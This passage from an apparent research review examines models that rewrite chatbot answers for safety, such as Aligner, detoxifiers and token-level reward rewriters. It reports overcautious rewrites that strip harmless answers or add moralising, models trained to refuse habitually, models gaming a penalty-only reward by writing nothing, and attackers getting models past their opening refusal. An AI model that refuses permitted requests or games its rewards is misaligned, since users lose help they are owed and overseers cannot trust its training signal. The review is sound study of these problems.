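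The router worked well. Even when built on the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 model, it scored above 80% on F1 and usually beat prompted models several times its size. The trained correctors were less impressive, because the same Granite models corrected drafts about as well when only prompted.

The training data may be part of the reason. Campbell and colleagues paired safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so the safe answers were not edits of the unsafe ones. From HarmfulQA they kept only the first reply in each conversation, and in the example they print, the "correction" just offers to help and asks what the user wants to know. Correctors trained on real edits might do better. The method also needs access to the upstream model's weights, which removes one of the main advantages of a separate rewriter. It handles only one kind of harm per answer.

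In *From Chaos to Cure*, Shang, Cheng and colleagues applied Aligner's approach to toxic wording. They located the toxic phrases at the start of a text, had ChatGPT replace only those, and let the upstream model continue from the cleaned-up opening. They then trained a small rewriter, first to copy text, to prevent over-correction, and then to turn the original text into the clean version. On one set of toxic openings, the rewriter reduced the probability of toxic output from Mistral-7B from 62% to 6%, and perplexity improved. Without locating the toxic phrases first, the probability fell only to 12%, which suggests that precise edits make better training data. The upstream models again had no safety training, and the test covered only toxicity.

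### Can a small rewriter improve a much stronger model?

Ji and colleagues argue that a small model is enough because improving an answer is easier than writing one. The upstream model handles the question, so the rewriter can focus on values. This is plausible for insults and obviously dangerous suggestions, but a small model may miss a dose that is too high or replace correct information with an error.

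Whether a rewriter fixes more drafts than it spoils depends on how many were bad to begin with. If 20% of drafts are bad and the rewriter fixes half of them, it comes out ahead as long as it spoils fewer than 1 in 8 of the good ones. If only 1% are bad, that limit drops to about 1 in 200. A rewriter that improves a weak model's outputs could therefore make a stronger model's outputs worse.

Gains tend to shrink as the upstream model improves. Yang and colleagues trained rewriters of 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters that take a list of aims, such as "harmless" or "humour", as part of the prompt. On HH-RLHF questions, the smallest rewriter raised the harmlessness win rate of Llama2-7B-Chat by 10 points, Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6 and GPT-3.5 by 1.4, but lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's by 3.8. The largest raised Claude's by 21.2 points, so a larger rewriter can offset the shrinking gains, at least on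 this test. All these win rates are against the dataset's reference answers, and the rewriters trained on that dataset, which probably helped them.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested editing on harder questions. They had people write feedback on chatbot answers and had others edit the answers to follow it. They trained two models from Llama 3.3 70B on this data, one to write feedback and one to edit. They left out unsafe prompts, so the results are only about helpfulness.

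| System | AlpacaEval (easier questions) | Arena Hard (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with feedback and editing | 36.9 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron 70B, with feedback and editing | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| Nemotron 70B, with editing only | 67.4 | 84.5 |

Nemotron 70B is much stronger than the model the editor was built from. Feedback and editing raised its Arena Hard score by 2 points, which could be chance, compared with 12 points for Llama 3.3. Editing without feedback, which is how Aligner works, gave the best result on easy questions but no improvement on hard ones. Aligner did improve a strong model, raising GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval score from 55.0 to 58.3, but that may be weak evidence of how well it works on harder questions.

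Editing did better when Wang and colleagues used more computation. They generated eight drafts per question, edited each using many pieces of feedback, and picked the best result, which scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Picking the best of 16 unedited answers used a similar amount of computation and scored 88.5. This is a fairer test of editing against best-of-N than the one for Aligner. With a better model choosing the final answer, the editing score rose to 92.7. In a small check of the full system, people preferred the edited answer in 16 cases and the original in 7, and rated 21 about the same.

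There is less evidence about how often rewriters make good answers worse. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4's score by 0.1% on a mathematics test, 0.7% on a general knowledge test and 1.9% (about three problems) on a programming test. It therefore did no measurable damage, probably because it mostly copied GPT-4's answers. IBM's results suggest that Aligner copies less reliably when a safe answer touches on a sensitive subject.

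None of these experiments measured how often a small rewriter catches subtle harm in a strong model's answers. The tests by Hu and colleagues come closest, with the small model Qwen3-4B rewriting flagged drafts from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 as safely as GPT-5 did, but a separate filter had already found the few harmful drafts. A small model may well be able to repair a strong model's answer once something else has found the problem, but finding it is much harder.

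## What do rewriters change in the text?

A rewriter may delete one word or discard the whole draft, depending largely on its training pairs. The table lists the changes roughly in order of size. The examples come from Zhang and colleagues' SafeConv, Dementieva and colleagues' multilingual detoxification data, and Ji and colleagues' sample outputs for Aligner. The word swap is translated from German and the softened claim from Amharic.

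| Change | Before | After | Pairs that mainly teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an insult | "He is such a stupid person." | "He is such a person." | Paraphrase pairs |
| Swap a word | "What a crappy year." | "What a bad year." | Paraphrase pairs |
| Soften a claim | "You trash, I don't want to see you now." | "You are not a good person. I don't want to see you now." | Paraphrase pairs |
| Reverse a stance | The chatbot agrees that its IQ is low | "You may have some misunderstandings." | Replies written for the conversation, as in SafeConv |
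| Replace the advice | Take your daughter's tablet away | Talk to her about the rules | Correction pairs |
| Refuse | A veiled way to question someone's intelligence | Advice to be respectful and kind | Preference pairs, and any other pairs whose targets refuse |

The deletion is a real output of the SafeConv rewriter, but "He is such a person" still sounds rude as a reply to "That idiot lost his wallet again". Zhang and colleagues attribute partial edits like this to annotation errors. They attribute the rewriter's other common failure, copying the unsafe reply unchanged, to training pairs in which the unsafe and safe replies share most of their words.

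In one SafeConv training pair, a user doubts the chatbot's intelligence and the original reply agrees, but the target reply, written by an annotator, disagrees with the user. Agreeing could have been a harmless joke, so a rewriter that learns from this pair may contradict users for no good reason.

A comparison by Khondaker and colleagues supports the idea that the training pairs determine the size of the edit. They tested two BART models on posts from a range of websites. One was trained on ParaDetox, where the civil version often just drops the strong words, and the other on pairs that ChatGPT wrote. The ParaDetox model made 68% of the posts non-toxic and scored 82 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. The ChatGPT-trained model made 89% non-toxic but scored only 66 for similarity. However, it scored higher on word overlap, so the difference is clearer for meaning than for wording.

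Small edits also can't make every harmful request safe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety classifier that can locate the risky tokens in a user's prompt and replace them. These replacements made an average of 60.7% of unsafe prompts safe. In the rest, the harm probably lay in the request as a whole.

### How often people delete, rephrase or add

Dementieva and colleagues measured the types of edit in 1,000 human-written pairs for each of nine languages. They gave GPT-4 both sentences in each pair, asked how one had been changed into the other, and searched its answers for words such as "remove", "replace" and "add".

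| Language | Deleted | Rephrased | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Spanish | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| German | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Chinese | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| Arabic | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Hindi | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| Ukrainian | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| Russian | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Amharic | 45% | 44% | 11% |

On average, 55% of the edits were rephrasings, 37% were deletions and 9% were insertions. A model that learns from these pairs should therefore rarely add anything.

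The differences between languages may reflect the annotators more than the languages. Two people wrote all the German pairs, and the Chinese annotators had instructions to rewrite the toxic words, which could explain why they deleted so few. Native speakers checked GPT-4's descriptions of tone and its lists of toxic words, but the paper doesn't mention a similar check of the edit types.

The figures also cover only short sentences with vulgar wording that someone was able to clean up. They correspond to the first three rows of the table of changes and don't measure how often a response rewriter replaces advice or refuses.

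### Aligner's answers get longer or shorter

No one has published a similar count for chatbot answers, but Ji and colleagues report the average length of answers before and after Aligner corrected them, without giving the unit.

| Upstream model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 26 | 90 | +239% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 92 | +35% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 128 | +61% |
| Alpaca-7B | 67 | 66 | −1% |
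| Beaver-7B | 121 | 101 | −16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 164 | 161 | −2% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 269 | 202 | −25% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 286 | 210 | −26% |

Aligner tends to lengthen short answers and shorten long ones. The longest average answer length was about 11 times the shortest before correction and about three times afterwards. Aligner seems to move answers towards the lengths in its training data. All the drafts in that data came from open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, so it may contain few refusals as short as Claude 2's.

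These changes are much larger than the minimal edits that GPT-4 and Llama 2 were told to make when they wrote corrections for the training data. If an average answer grows from 26 units to 90, at least 70% of the final text must be new. For GPT-4's answers, the figure is at least 38%. The human annotators' corrections, which had to be helpful as well as harmless, may partly explain the difference.

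Aligner can make answers safer without changing their average length. Alpaca's answers stayed the same length on average, yet they were among those that gained most in harmlessness. For example, Aligner can replace a list of ways to hurt someone with advice of similar length.

### Inside Aligner

Ji and colleagues varied how much Aligner edits by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. They extracted the pattern from a version based on Llama 2 7B in four steps:

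1. They had Aligner correct a set of draft answers.
2. They ran the model again on each question and draft, followed by the opening of either the draft itself (as if Aligner were copying) or the correction. They did this for openings of many lengths and recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.
3. They subtracted the activations for copying from those for correcting.
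4. They reduced these differences to a single vector v with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most.

The paper's formulas seem to swap the labels for copying and correcting, but this would only reverse the sign of v.

To test the vector, Ji and colleagues added α × v to the activations while Aligner was writing, for various values of α. They measured the amount of editing with the Levenshtein ratio:

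D = (fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the rewrite) / (tokens in the draft).

Changing two tokens in a 20-token draft gives a D of 0.1. The average D varied almost linearly with α, with an R² of about 0.93.

This is good evidence that v influences how much Aligner edits, because changing v's strength directly changed the output, but it doesn't show that heavier editing makes answers safer. D counts useful corrections and padding in the same way, and it has no upper limit. When Aligner expanded GPT-4's seven-word refusal to recommend brothels in Tokyo into 97 words, D was about 13, counting words instead of tokens. A few expansions like that could dominate an average. The vector might therefore partly represent length, or a habit of adding stock advice. Measuring harm and helpfulness at each value of α would help distinguish these possibilities.

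There is much less evidence for the claim that the early layers determine how much to correct. Ji and colleagues show how active v was in each layer for only two question-answer pairs, one that Aligner corrected and one that it mostly copied, over the first 20 tokens of output. The claim could be right, but two examples can't establish it, and activity in a layer doesn't prove that the layer determines the amount of correction. A better test would add v only to the early layers, then only to the later ones, and compare the effect on D.

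### Over-correction

The Tokyo rewrite is a clear case of over-correction. The user had asked for "legit" brothels that were open to foreigners. GPT-4's draft was a curt but inoffensive refusal, so there was nothing unsafe to remove. Aligner's version adds that sex with minors or non-consenting people is illegal. The user had mentioned neither, so a reader could fairly take this as an accusation.

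In another printed example, a parent has caught their daughter watching YouTube against the rules. Alpaca's draft recommends taking away her tablet, which is strict but ordinary parenting. Aligner expands the answer from 13 words to 95 and recommends an honest conversation instead of taking the tablet away. It then suggests a system for earning back her privileges, which makes sense only if the parent has taken them away.

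In the refusal example in the table of changes, a user asked for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggested "You certainly have an interesting perspective" and added a reminder to be respectful. Aligner removed the suggestion and kept the reminder. The suggested insult was very mild, so the user lost the whole answer for very little gain in safety.

Njeh and colleagues treat "Do you think prisons have emergency exits?" as a toxic query. They argue that knowing where the exits are and how they work could help someone plan an escape. But the question is only whether the exits exist, and answering yes, with a mention of fire safety, would not help a prisoner escape. They raise a similar concern about the Tylenol request, but most of the information involved is a safety warning, and a rewriter that removes it could make an overdose more likely.

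The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but Azmat and colleagues found that Aligner substantially rewrote 22–59% of safe responses, which suggests that the problem is common. Some of those rewrites may have been improvements, so the effect on the quality of ordinary answers also matters.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting improves answers to ordinary questions. Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, and found that it improved the answers of all 11 upstream models. GPT-4 gained 5% with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, which is a net gain of only four questions if this is a net win rate. *D-Judge* (2026) reported that the average MT-Bench score fell from 8.99 out of 10 without rewriting to 8.21 with Aligner and 8.34 with the paper's own rewriter. The comparison may be biased against Aligner because the paper proposes a competing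 method, but that method lowered the score nearly as much. When the original answers are this good, rewriting all of them probably does more harm than good on ordinary questions.

### Lost facts, new claims and moralising

A rewriter can make nearly every answer safe and still lose useful content. In *PolicyMem* (2026), a safety classifier accepted 99.1% of flagged answers after one rewrite, but only 77% of rewrites succeeded on all three of safety, preserving information and helpfulness. The average safety score was 3.98 out of 4, so most of the failures must have been in preserving information or helpfulness.

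Rewriters sometimes weaken a warning. When a user says that their dog has soiled the floor for the first time in ages, the draft from Llama2-70B-Chat says the dog may be sick. Aligner's version encourages the user to stay calm and says, correctly, that there could be many reasons, "not necessarily sickness", but this plays down the one possibility that might need a vet.

Rewriters can also add unsupported claims. Another user says they have put together a shelf with odd parts. The draft congratulates them and offers to help with any concerns about stability or durability. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner removes the mention of stability and adds an assurance that the shelf "will be sturdy and functional". The draft was safer for anyone who planned to put something heavy on the shelf.

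Other additions are irrelevant. One user crudely demands a social security number to steal the chatbot's identity. Llama2-70B-Chat refuses, and Aligner copies the first two sentences of the refusal word for word. It then advises the user to protect their own personal information and to contact a financial adviser or the police if they are worried about their bank account.

Many of the additions are moral advice. "It's important to" or "it is important to" appears in five of the eight rewrites that Ji and colleagues print, and in three of the eight drafts. The examples are few and hand-picked, so they don't give a reliable rate.

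Aligner can also make an answer less preachy. When a user calls Black Lives Matter supporters thugs, Llama2-70B-Chat begins by refusing to answer on the grounds that the question is harmful and toxic. Aligner replaces that opening with an acknowledgment that the user may have concerns. It keeps the explanation of what the movement is about, which is more likely than a reprimand to persuade someone.

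### The writer's tone

Tone matters most when the text comes from a person, as in Roblox's chat. The best recent measurements of changes in tone are for general writing assistants, not safety rewriters. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four open models to polish people's messages without changing the meaning. They then tested how well a trained classifier could still judge the writer's state of mind, comparing its judgments with human labels of the original messages.

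Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the tokens. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers such as "very" from 65%. On the rewritten messages, the classifier kept 42% of its ability to rank by toxicity and 67% by politeness, but 86% by distress, 93% by emotional intensity and 98% by topic. Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the tokens, and the classifier kept at least 94% of its ability on every measure.

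Detoxifiers are meant to remove signs of hostility, but they can also remove part of the message. Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which drops both the insult and the claim that a drunk person will be to blame.

The loss also makes it harder for moderators to find hostile writers. In a simulation where half the writers polished their messages, a ranking by toxicity correctly placed 73% of the most hostile writers who hadn't polished in the top tenth, but only 6% of those who had. Retraining the classifier on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal, because polishing had made messages with very different levels of hostility almost the same. A platform that rewrites messages should therefore keep the originals for moderation.

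Asking for a lighter edit helps only somewhat. In Chen and Chen's experiments, models asked to fix only the grammar changed 3–6% of the tokens. But in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that even grammar-only edits significantly changed the meaning of people's essays. In a separate user study, heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Softening opinions is closer to the purpose of a safety rewriter than to that of a writing assistant, so a safety rewriter could well have a larger effect.

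### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

African American English has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" in some sentences. A rewriter could mistake these features for errors or rudeness. Toxicity classifiers already make a similar mistake. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as toxic. If a developer used such a classifier to decide which texts to rewrite, more texts in this dialect would go to the rewriter. Using the classifier as a reward would train the rewriter to remove the dialect.

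Making language models less toxic can harm their handling of minority dialects and identity terms more than other text, though researchers have not observed this in rewriters. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, more on African American English and on text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" than on English typical of white speakers. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The likely cause is that the dialect's features and these words are more common in toxic training examples. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also found a larger effect on African American English.

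Newer models still favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes earlier research in which models converting text between the dialect and standard English routinely lost the dialect's meaning and tone.

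How a rewriter should treat dialect in a chatbot's own answers is less obvious. The same paper cites a study in which speakers of African American English liked chatbots less when the chatbots used more features of the dialect. A rewriter doesn't need to add dialect to an answer, but it should keep any dialect in a quotation or in a story the user asked for. The case for keeping dialect is much stronger when the text is a person's own message. Alimova and colleagues took similar care with spelling in their Tatar data. Many people type Tatar using only Russian letters, so the annotators wrote two civil versions of sentences typed this way, one in the writer's spelling and one in standard Tatar.

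Rewriters can delete mentions of minority groups because the group's name looks like part of the abuse. The most common toxic terms that Dementieva and colleagues extracted include a German word for asylum seekers and a Chinese slang word for gay men. Both can be derogatory, but they also identify who the sentence is about. Deleting them may leave a polite sentence that no longer mentions the group, which a neutral replacement would avoid.

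One worked example in Yu and colleagues' prompt for detoxifying text uses a sentence saying that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay person. The sample rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". This removes gay people and the criticism of how the church treats them, and keeps only a general attack on the church. The prompt's instructions to preserve the original meaning and to remove "politically sensitive material" conflict in this case.

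A developer can test whether a rewriter changes harmless text more often because of its dialect or the group it mentions. To do this, the developer gives the rewriter harmless drafts that differ only in one of these respects and compares how often it changes each version.

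## Can the original model learn to write the safer answer itself?

The original model can learn to do this, at least in part. A developer with access to its weights can train it on the rewriter's output and then run it without the rewriter. In the Aligner experiments, this kept the safety gain, but some training methods made the answers much less helpful.

### Turning rewrites into training data

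The upstream model answers a set of prompts and the rewriter corrects the answers, which gives triples of a prompt q, a draft d and a rewrite c. Supervised fine-tuning trains the upstream model to produce c when given q, using only the prompts and rewrites. For RLHF or DPO, c and d form a preference pair, with c as the chosen answer and d as the rejected one.

DPO minimises

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(c | q) / π₀(c | q)) − β log(π(d | q) / π₀(d | q)))],

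where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the rewrite by a larger factor than that of the draft.

The model writes one token at a time, so any opening that the draft and rewrite share adds the same amount to both terms in the DPO loss and cancels out. If the rewrite only drops "you moron" from the end of a sentence, the text before the insult doesn't affect the loss. But if the rewrite begins with "I'm sorry", nothing cancels, and the model can reduce the loss just by starting more answers with an apology.

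The upstream model can also write the corrections itself. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had each model list expressions it classified as toxic in its own free writing. When a listed expression appeared during later generation, the model checked whether the sentence was actually toxic and rewrote it if so. They then used DPO to train each model on the original and rewritten sentences.

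They tested four small chat models on prompts designed to draw out hateful text. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs before and after training on different pairs:

| Model | Before | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Its own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
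| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

Pairs made from a model's own mistakes seem to teach it more than pairs from elsewhere. Part of the advantage may come from the prompts, though, because the self-written pairs and the test both used the ToxiGen dataset. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 3B, Zhang, Jiang and Zou gave the same 6,000 prompts to a method that uses an outside model to rewrite answers. Training on its output left 14.4% of answers toxic, compared with 11.4% after training on the model's own rewrites, so an outside rewriter was not necessary here.

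### Retraining on Aligner's rewrites

Ji and colleagues trained three models on Aligner's corrections and compared each with its original version on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. These are average net win rates over the two tests, in percent:

| Upstream model | Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +14.0 | +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
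| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | Supervised fine-tuning | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | Supervised fine-tuning | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both helpfulness and harmlessness at every size. When Aligner instead corrected Alpaca-7B's answers at run time, the averages on the same tests were +36.6% for helpfulness and +58.9% for harmlessness. Fine-tuning matched Aligner on harmlessness but achieved less than half its gain in helpfulness.

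Ji and colleagues attribute the losses under RLHF and DPO to a drift towards cautious answers with little information. They suggest that learning a reward model and optimising against it adds noise and loses information, whereas supervised fine-tuning copies the target directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO has no separate reward model and lost the most helpfulness.

Another possibility is that preference training exaggerates the difference between draft and rewrite. Most of the test questions are harmful, and if the training questions are similar, the most common difference will be that the rewrite is more cautious. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to be as cautious as the rewrites, but preference training can make it more cautious than they are. The RLHF result for the 13-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation well, since its helpfulness rose by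 46.0% on BeaverTails and fell by 2.9% on HarmfulQA.

Ji and colleagues present these results as a small model teaching a larger one, which matters if people eventually need to supervise models more capable than any available corrector. But by their description of the data, the drafts all came from Alpaca-7B, so the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models learned from corrections of a weaker model's answers rather than their own. The experiment shows that such data can make a large model safer, but it doesn't test whether a small rewriter can find and fix a large model's mistakes.

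### Three rounds of training

Developers often repeat preference training several times. The reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but the upstream model's answers change with every round, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike its training data. Its errors can accumulate, and it may, for example, give longer answers higher scores whether or not they are safe. A rewriter can help by correcting the upstream model's current answers, which provides new pairs of original and corrected answers for each round.

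Ji and colleagues tried this on Alpaca2-7B. Their baseline was three rounds of RLHF and DPO on preference data from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained three successive rewriters on the same data and used them to create new pairs from the upstream model's answers. With the rewriters, answers became safer and helpfulness rose in every round. The baseline made answers more helpful but left them unsafe.

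These results appear only in a graph, and the rise in helpfulness is hard to reconcile with the single-round results, where RLHF and DPO on draft–rewrite pairs made Alpaca-7B much less helpful. The upstream model and the rewriter's training data both differed, and either difference could explain the conflict. Relying on the three-round method without measuring helpfulness after each round would be risky.

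### Using a rewriter to give rewards

An ordinary reward model gives a whole answer one score, so the upstream model must infer which words were at fault. A rewriter can identify those words. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, turned a rewriter into a reward model that scores every token.

They trained it on ordinary preference pairs with the loss

L = −E[log P(chosen | prompt, rejected) + log P(chosen | prompt, chosen)].

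The first term teaches the model to turn a rejected answer into the chosen one, and the second, an identity mapping, teaches it to leave a chosen answer alone. Scoring a new answer then takes three steps:

1. The rewriter reads the prompt and the answer and writes its own version.
2. Each token of the answer scores +1 until the two versions differ.
3. From there on, the rewriter sees the answer up to each position and predicts the next token. A token that differs from its prediction scores −1, and a token that matches scores 0.

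Suppose a user asks why their file has disappeared, and the answer is "You restarted before saving, you moron. Check the backup folder." The rewriter's version is "You restarted before saving. Check the backup folder." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the scores might be:

| Answer | Rewriter's choice at that point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You restarted before saving | The same | +1 for each word |
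| , | . | −1 |
| you | but | −1 |
| moron | can | −1 |
| . Check the backup folder. | The same | 0 for each token |

The upstream model learns to keep the explanation and avoid the insult. It gets no credit for the advice about the backup folder, however good, because the advice comes after the point where the versions diverged. Zhou and colleagues chose this rule to avoid reinforcing any part of an answer that had already gone wrong.

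The method needs the positive scores. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative ones, the models learned to avoid penalties by writing nothing, in 68.5% of cases for Gemma 2B and 86% for Llama 2 7B. The method also compares exact tokens, so an equally good synonym can score −1.

The main safety experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 judged safety against the starting model, a separate reward model scored helpfulness, and MT-Bench tested general ability:

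| Model | Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None (starting model) | 50% | −3.45 | 5.59 |
| Gemma 2B | Ordinary reward model | 59% | −9.57 | 5.09 |
| Gemma 2B | Rewriter's token scores | 88% | −4.14 | 5.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | None (starting model) | 50% | −2.65 | 5.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary reward model | 60% | −12.23 | 5.23 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rewriter's token scores | 81% | −4.03 | 5.51 |

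With the ordinary reward model, both models learned to refuse habitually, which explains why their helpfulness collapsed. The token scores made them safer with a much smaller loss of helpfulness. When Zhou and colleagues summed the token scores into one total per answer, safety win rates fell to 71% and 64%, and helpfulness fell to −9.16 and −8.22. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which tokens to change.

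They also compared the trained models with the simpler option of having the same rewriter correct the starting model's answers. The trained models won by 77% for Gemma and 82% for Llama. This is compatible with the Aligner experiments, where a run-time rewriter beat RLHF, including on PKU-SafeRLHF, because RLHF there used an ordinary reward model, which also did badly in this experiment. Together, the two papers suggest that a run-time rewriter can beat ordinary RLHF and that training on token scores can beat both.

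This ranking is tentative because the rewriters differed too. The one in the reward experiment learned from PKU-SafeRLHF's separate, deliberately dissimilar answers, which are poor examples of editing. A rewriter trained on real corrections would be harder to outperform at run time, but it might also provide better rewards.

### Rewriting text before a model learns from it

Rewriting can start even earlier, with the text that a model learns from in the first place. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a collection of hate speech so that other models could train on it without picking up the hate. A Qwen 2.5 model received instructions to rewrite each post, while a small model trained on the original posts indicated which words to avoid. For every next word, the system computed

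s′ = s − α × m × |s_toxic|,

where s is the rewriting model's score for the word and s_toxic is the small model's score. The factor m is 1 for the words that the small model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and 0 for all others. The strength α grows as the two models disagree more. This is similar to MaRCo's use of an anti-expert, except that it leaves most words' scores alone. The system wrote several versions of each post and kept the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

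Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten posts. For GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% to 18%, and for Falcon-7B it fell from 59% to 13%. (The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting point as 42%, but that is the result for the best rival methods.) Toxicity about disability, a subject left out of the rewritten data, also fell, from 40% to 19% for GPT2-XL. Instructions alone, without the small model and the choice among versions, reduced GPT2-XL's 54% chance only to 48%.

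This made the models' writing duller, and the variety of two-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output roughly halved. Falcon-7B's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 39.3% to 35.1%. The toxicity figures may be too favourable, because the same classifier helped choose the rewrites and graded the results. The method is meant for pre-training data, but all four models had already been pre-trained on ordinary web text.

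In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsafe passages to explain the danger or the history. One web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This rewriting is much freer than detoxification because it adds a good deal that the original lacked.

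They measured how often the finished models complied with harmful requests. After pre-training, every model had ordinary safety training and then further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pre-training text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text that had scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
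| Plus refusals based on text that had scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on the worst text | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without any text on dangerous subjects doesn't learn how to respond to them. Rewriting the unsafe text lowered the rate of unsafe responses, but refusals and moral lessons together lowered it by more. Marking unsafe passages with a special tag, and steering the model away from that tag during generation, lowered the rate to about 8%.

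In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a small-scale study of social bias, deleting toxic sentences from the training text reduced the model's bias much more than rewriting them. The sentences made up 3.4% of the text, and rewriting them barely reduced bias. Rewriting slightly improved the model's performance, while deletion slightly hurt it. The rewriting model may have added its own biases to the text. The two studies measured different things, so deletion could reduce prejudice and still leave a model less prepared for harmful requests.

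Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative Data Refinement* that rewriting a whole pre-training set could take up to a third as much computation as a training run on the same data. A smaller rewriting model would reduce this, and later training runs can reuse the cleaned text.

### Training in safe answers directly

A developer can also skip the rewriter and reward the original model for giving the answers a good rewriter would give. OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a slightly more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

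GPT-5 instead learned to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer earned

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives count as helpful even when the model declines the request itself. Dangerous instructions might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But as with the joint score for rewrites, one quality can make up for the other. A mildly unsafe answer with 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn about 0.67 and beat the safe alternative.

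Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly harmless or malicious requests. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, and rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's.

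The answers that still broke the rules also tended to be less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method can't account for the whole difference.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this work as part of a wider shift from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. A rewriter can add less to the responses of a model that already explains itself and offers alternatives than it could to GPT-4's one-line refusals.

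Training can also teach a model to stop partway through a bad answer, somewhat as Stream Aligner corrects answers sentence by sentence, but without a second model. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that safety-trained models rarely refuse once they have started answering. On 800 harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that. An attacker who gets the model past its opening words will therefore probably get a harmful answer.

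The proposed method, DeRTa, trains on a harmful request q, a safe answer r and a harmful answer h:

L = −E[log P(r | q, first k tokens of h)] − E[Σ log P("sorry" | q, first t tokens of h)].

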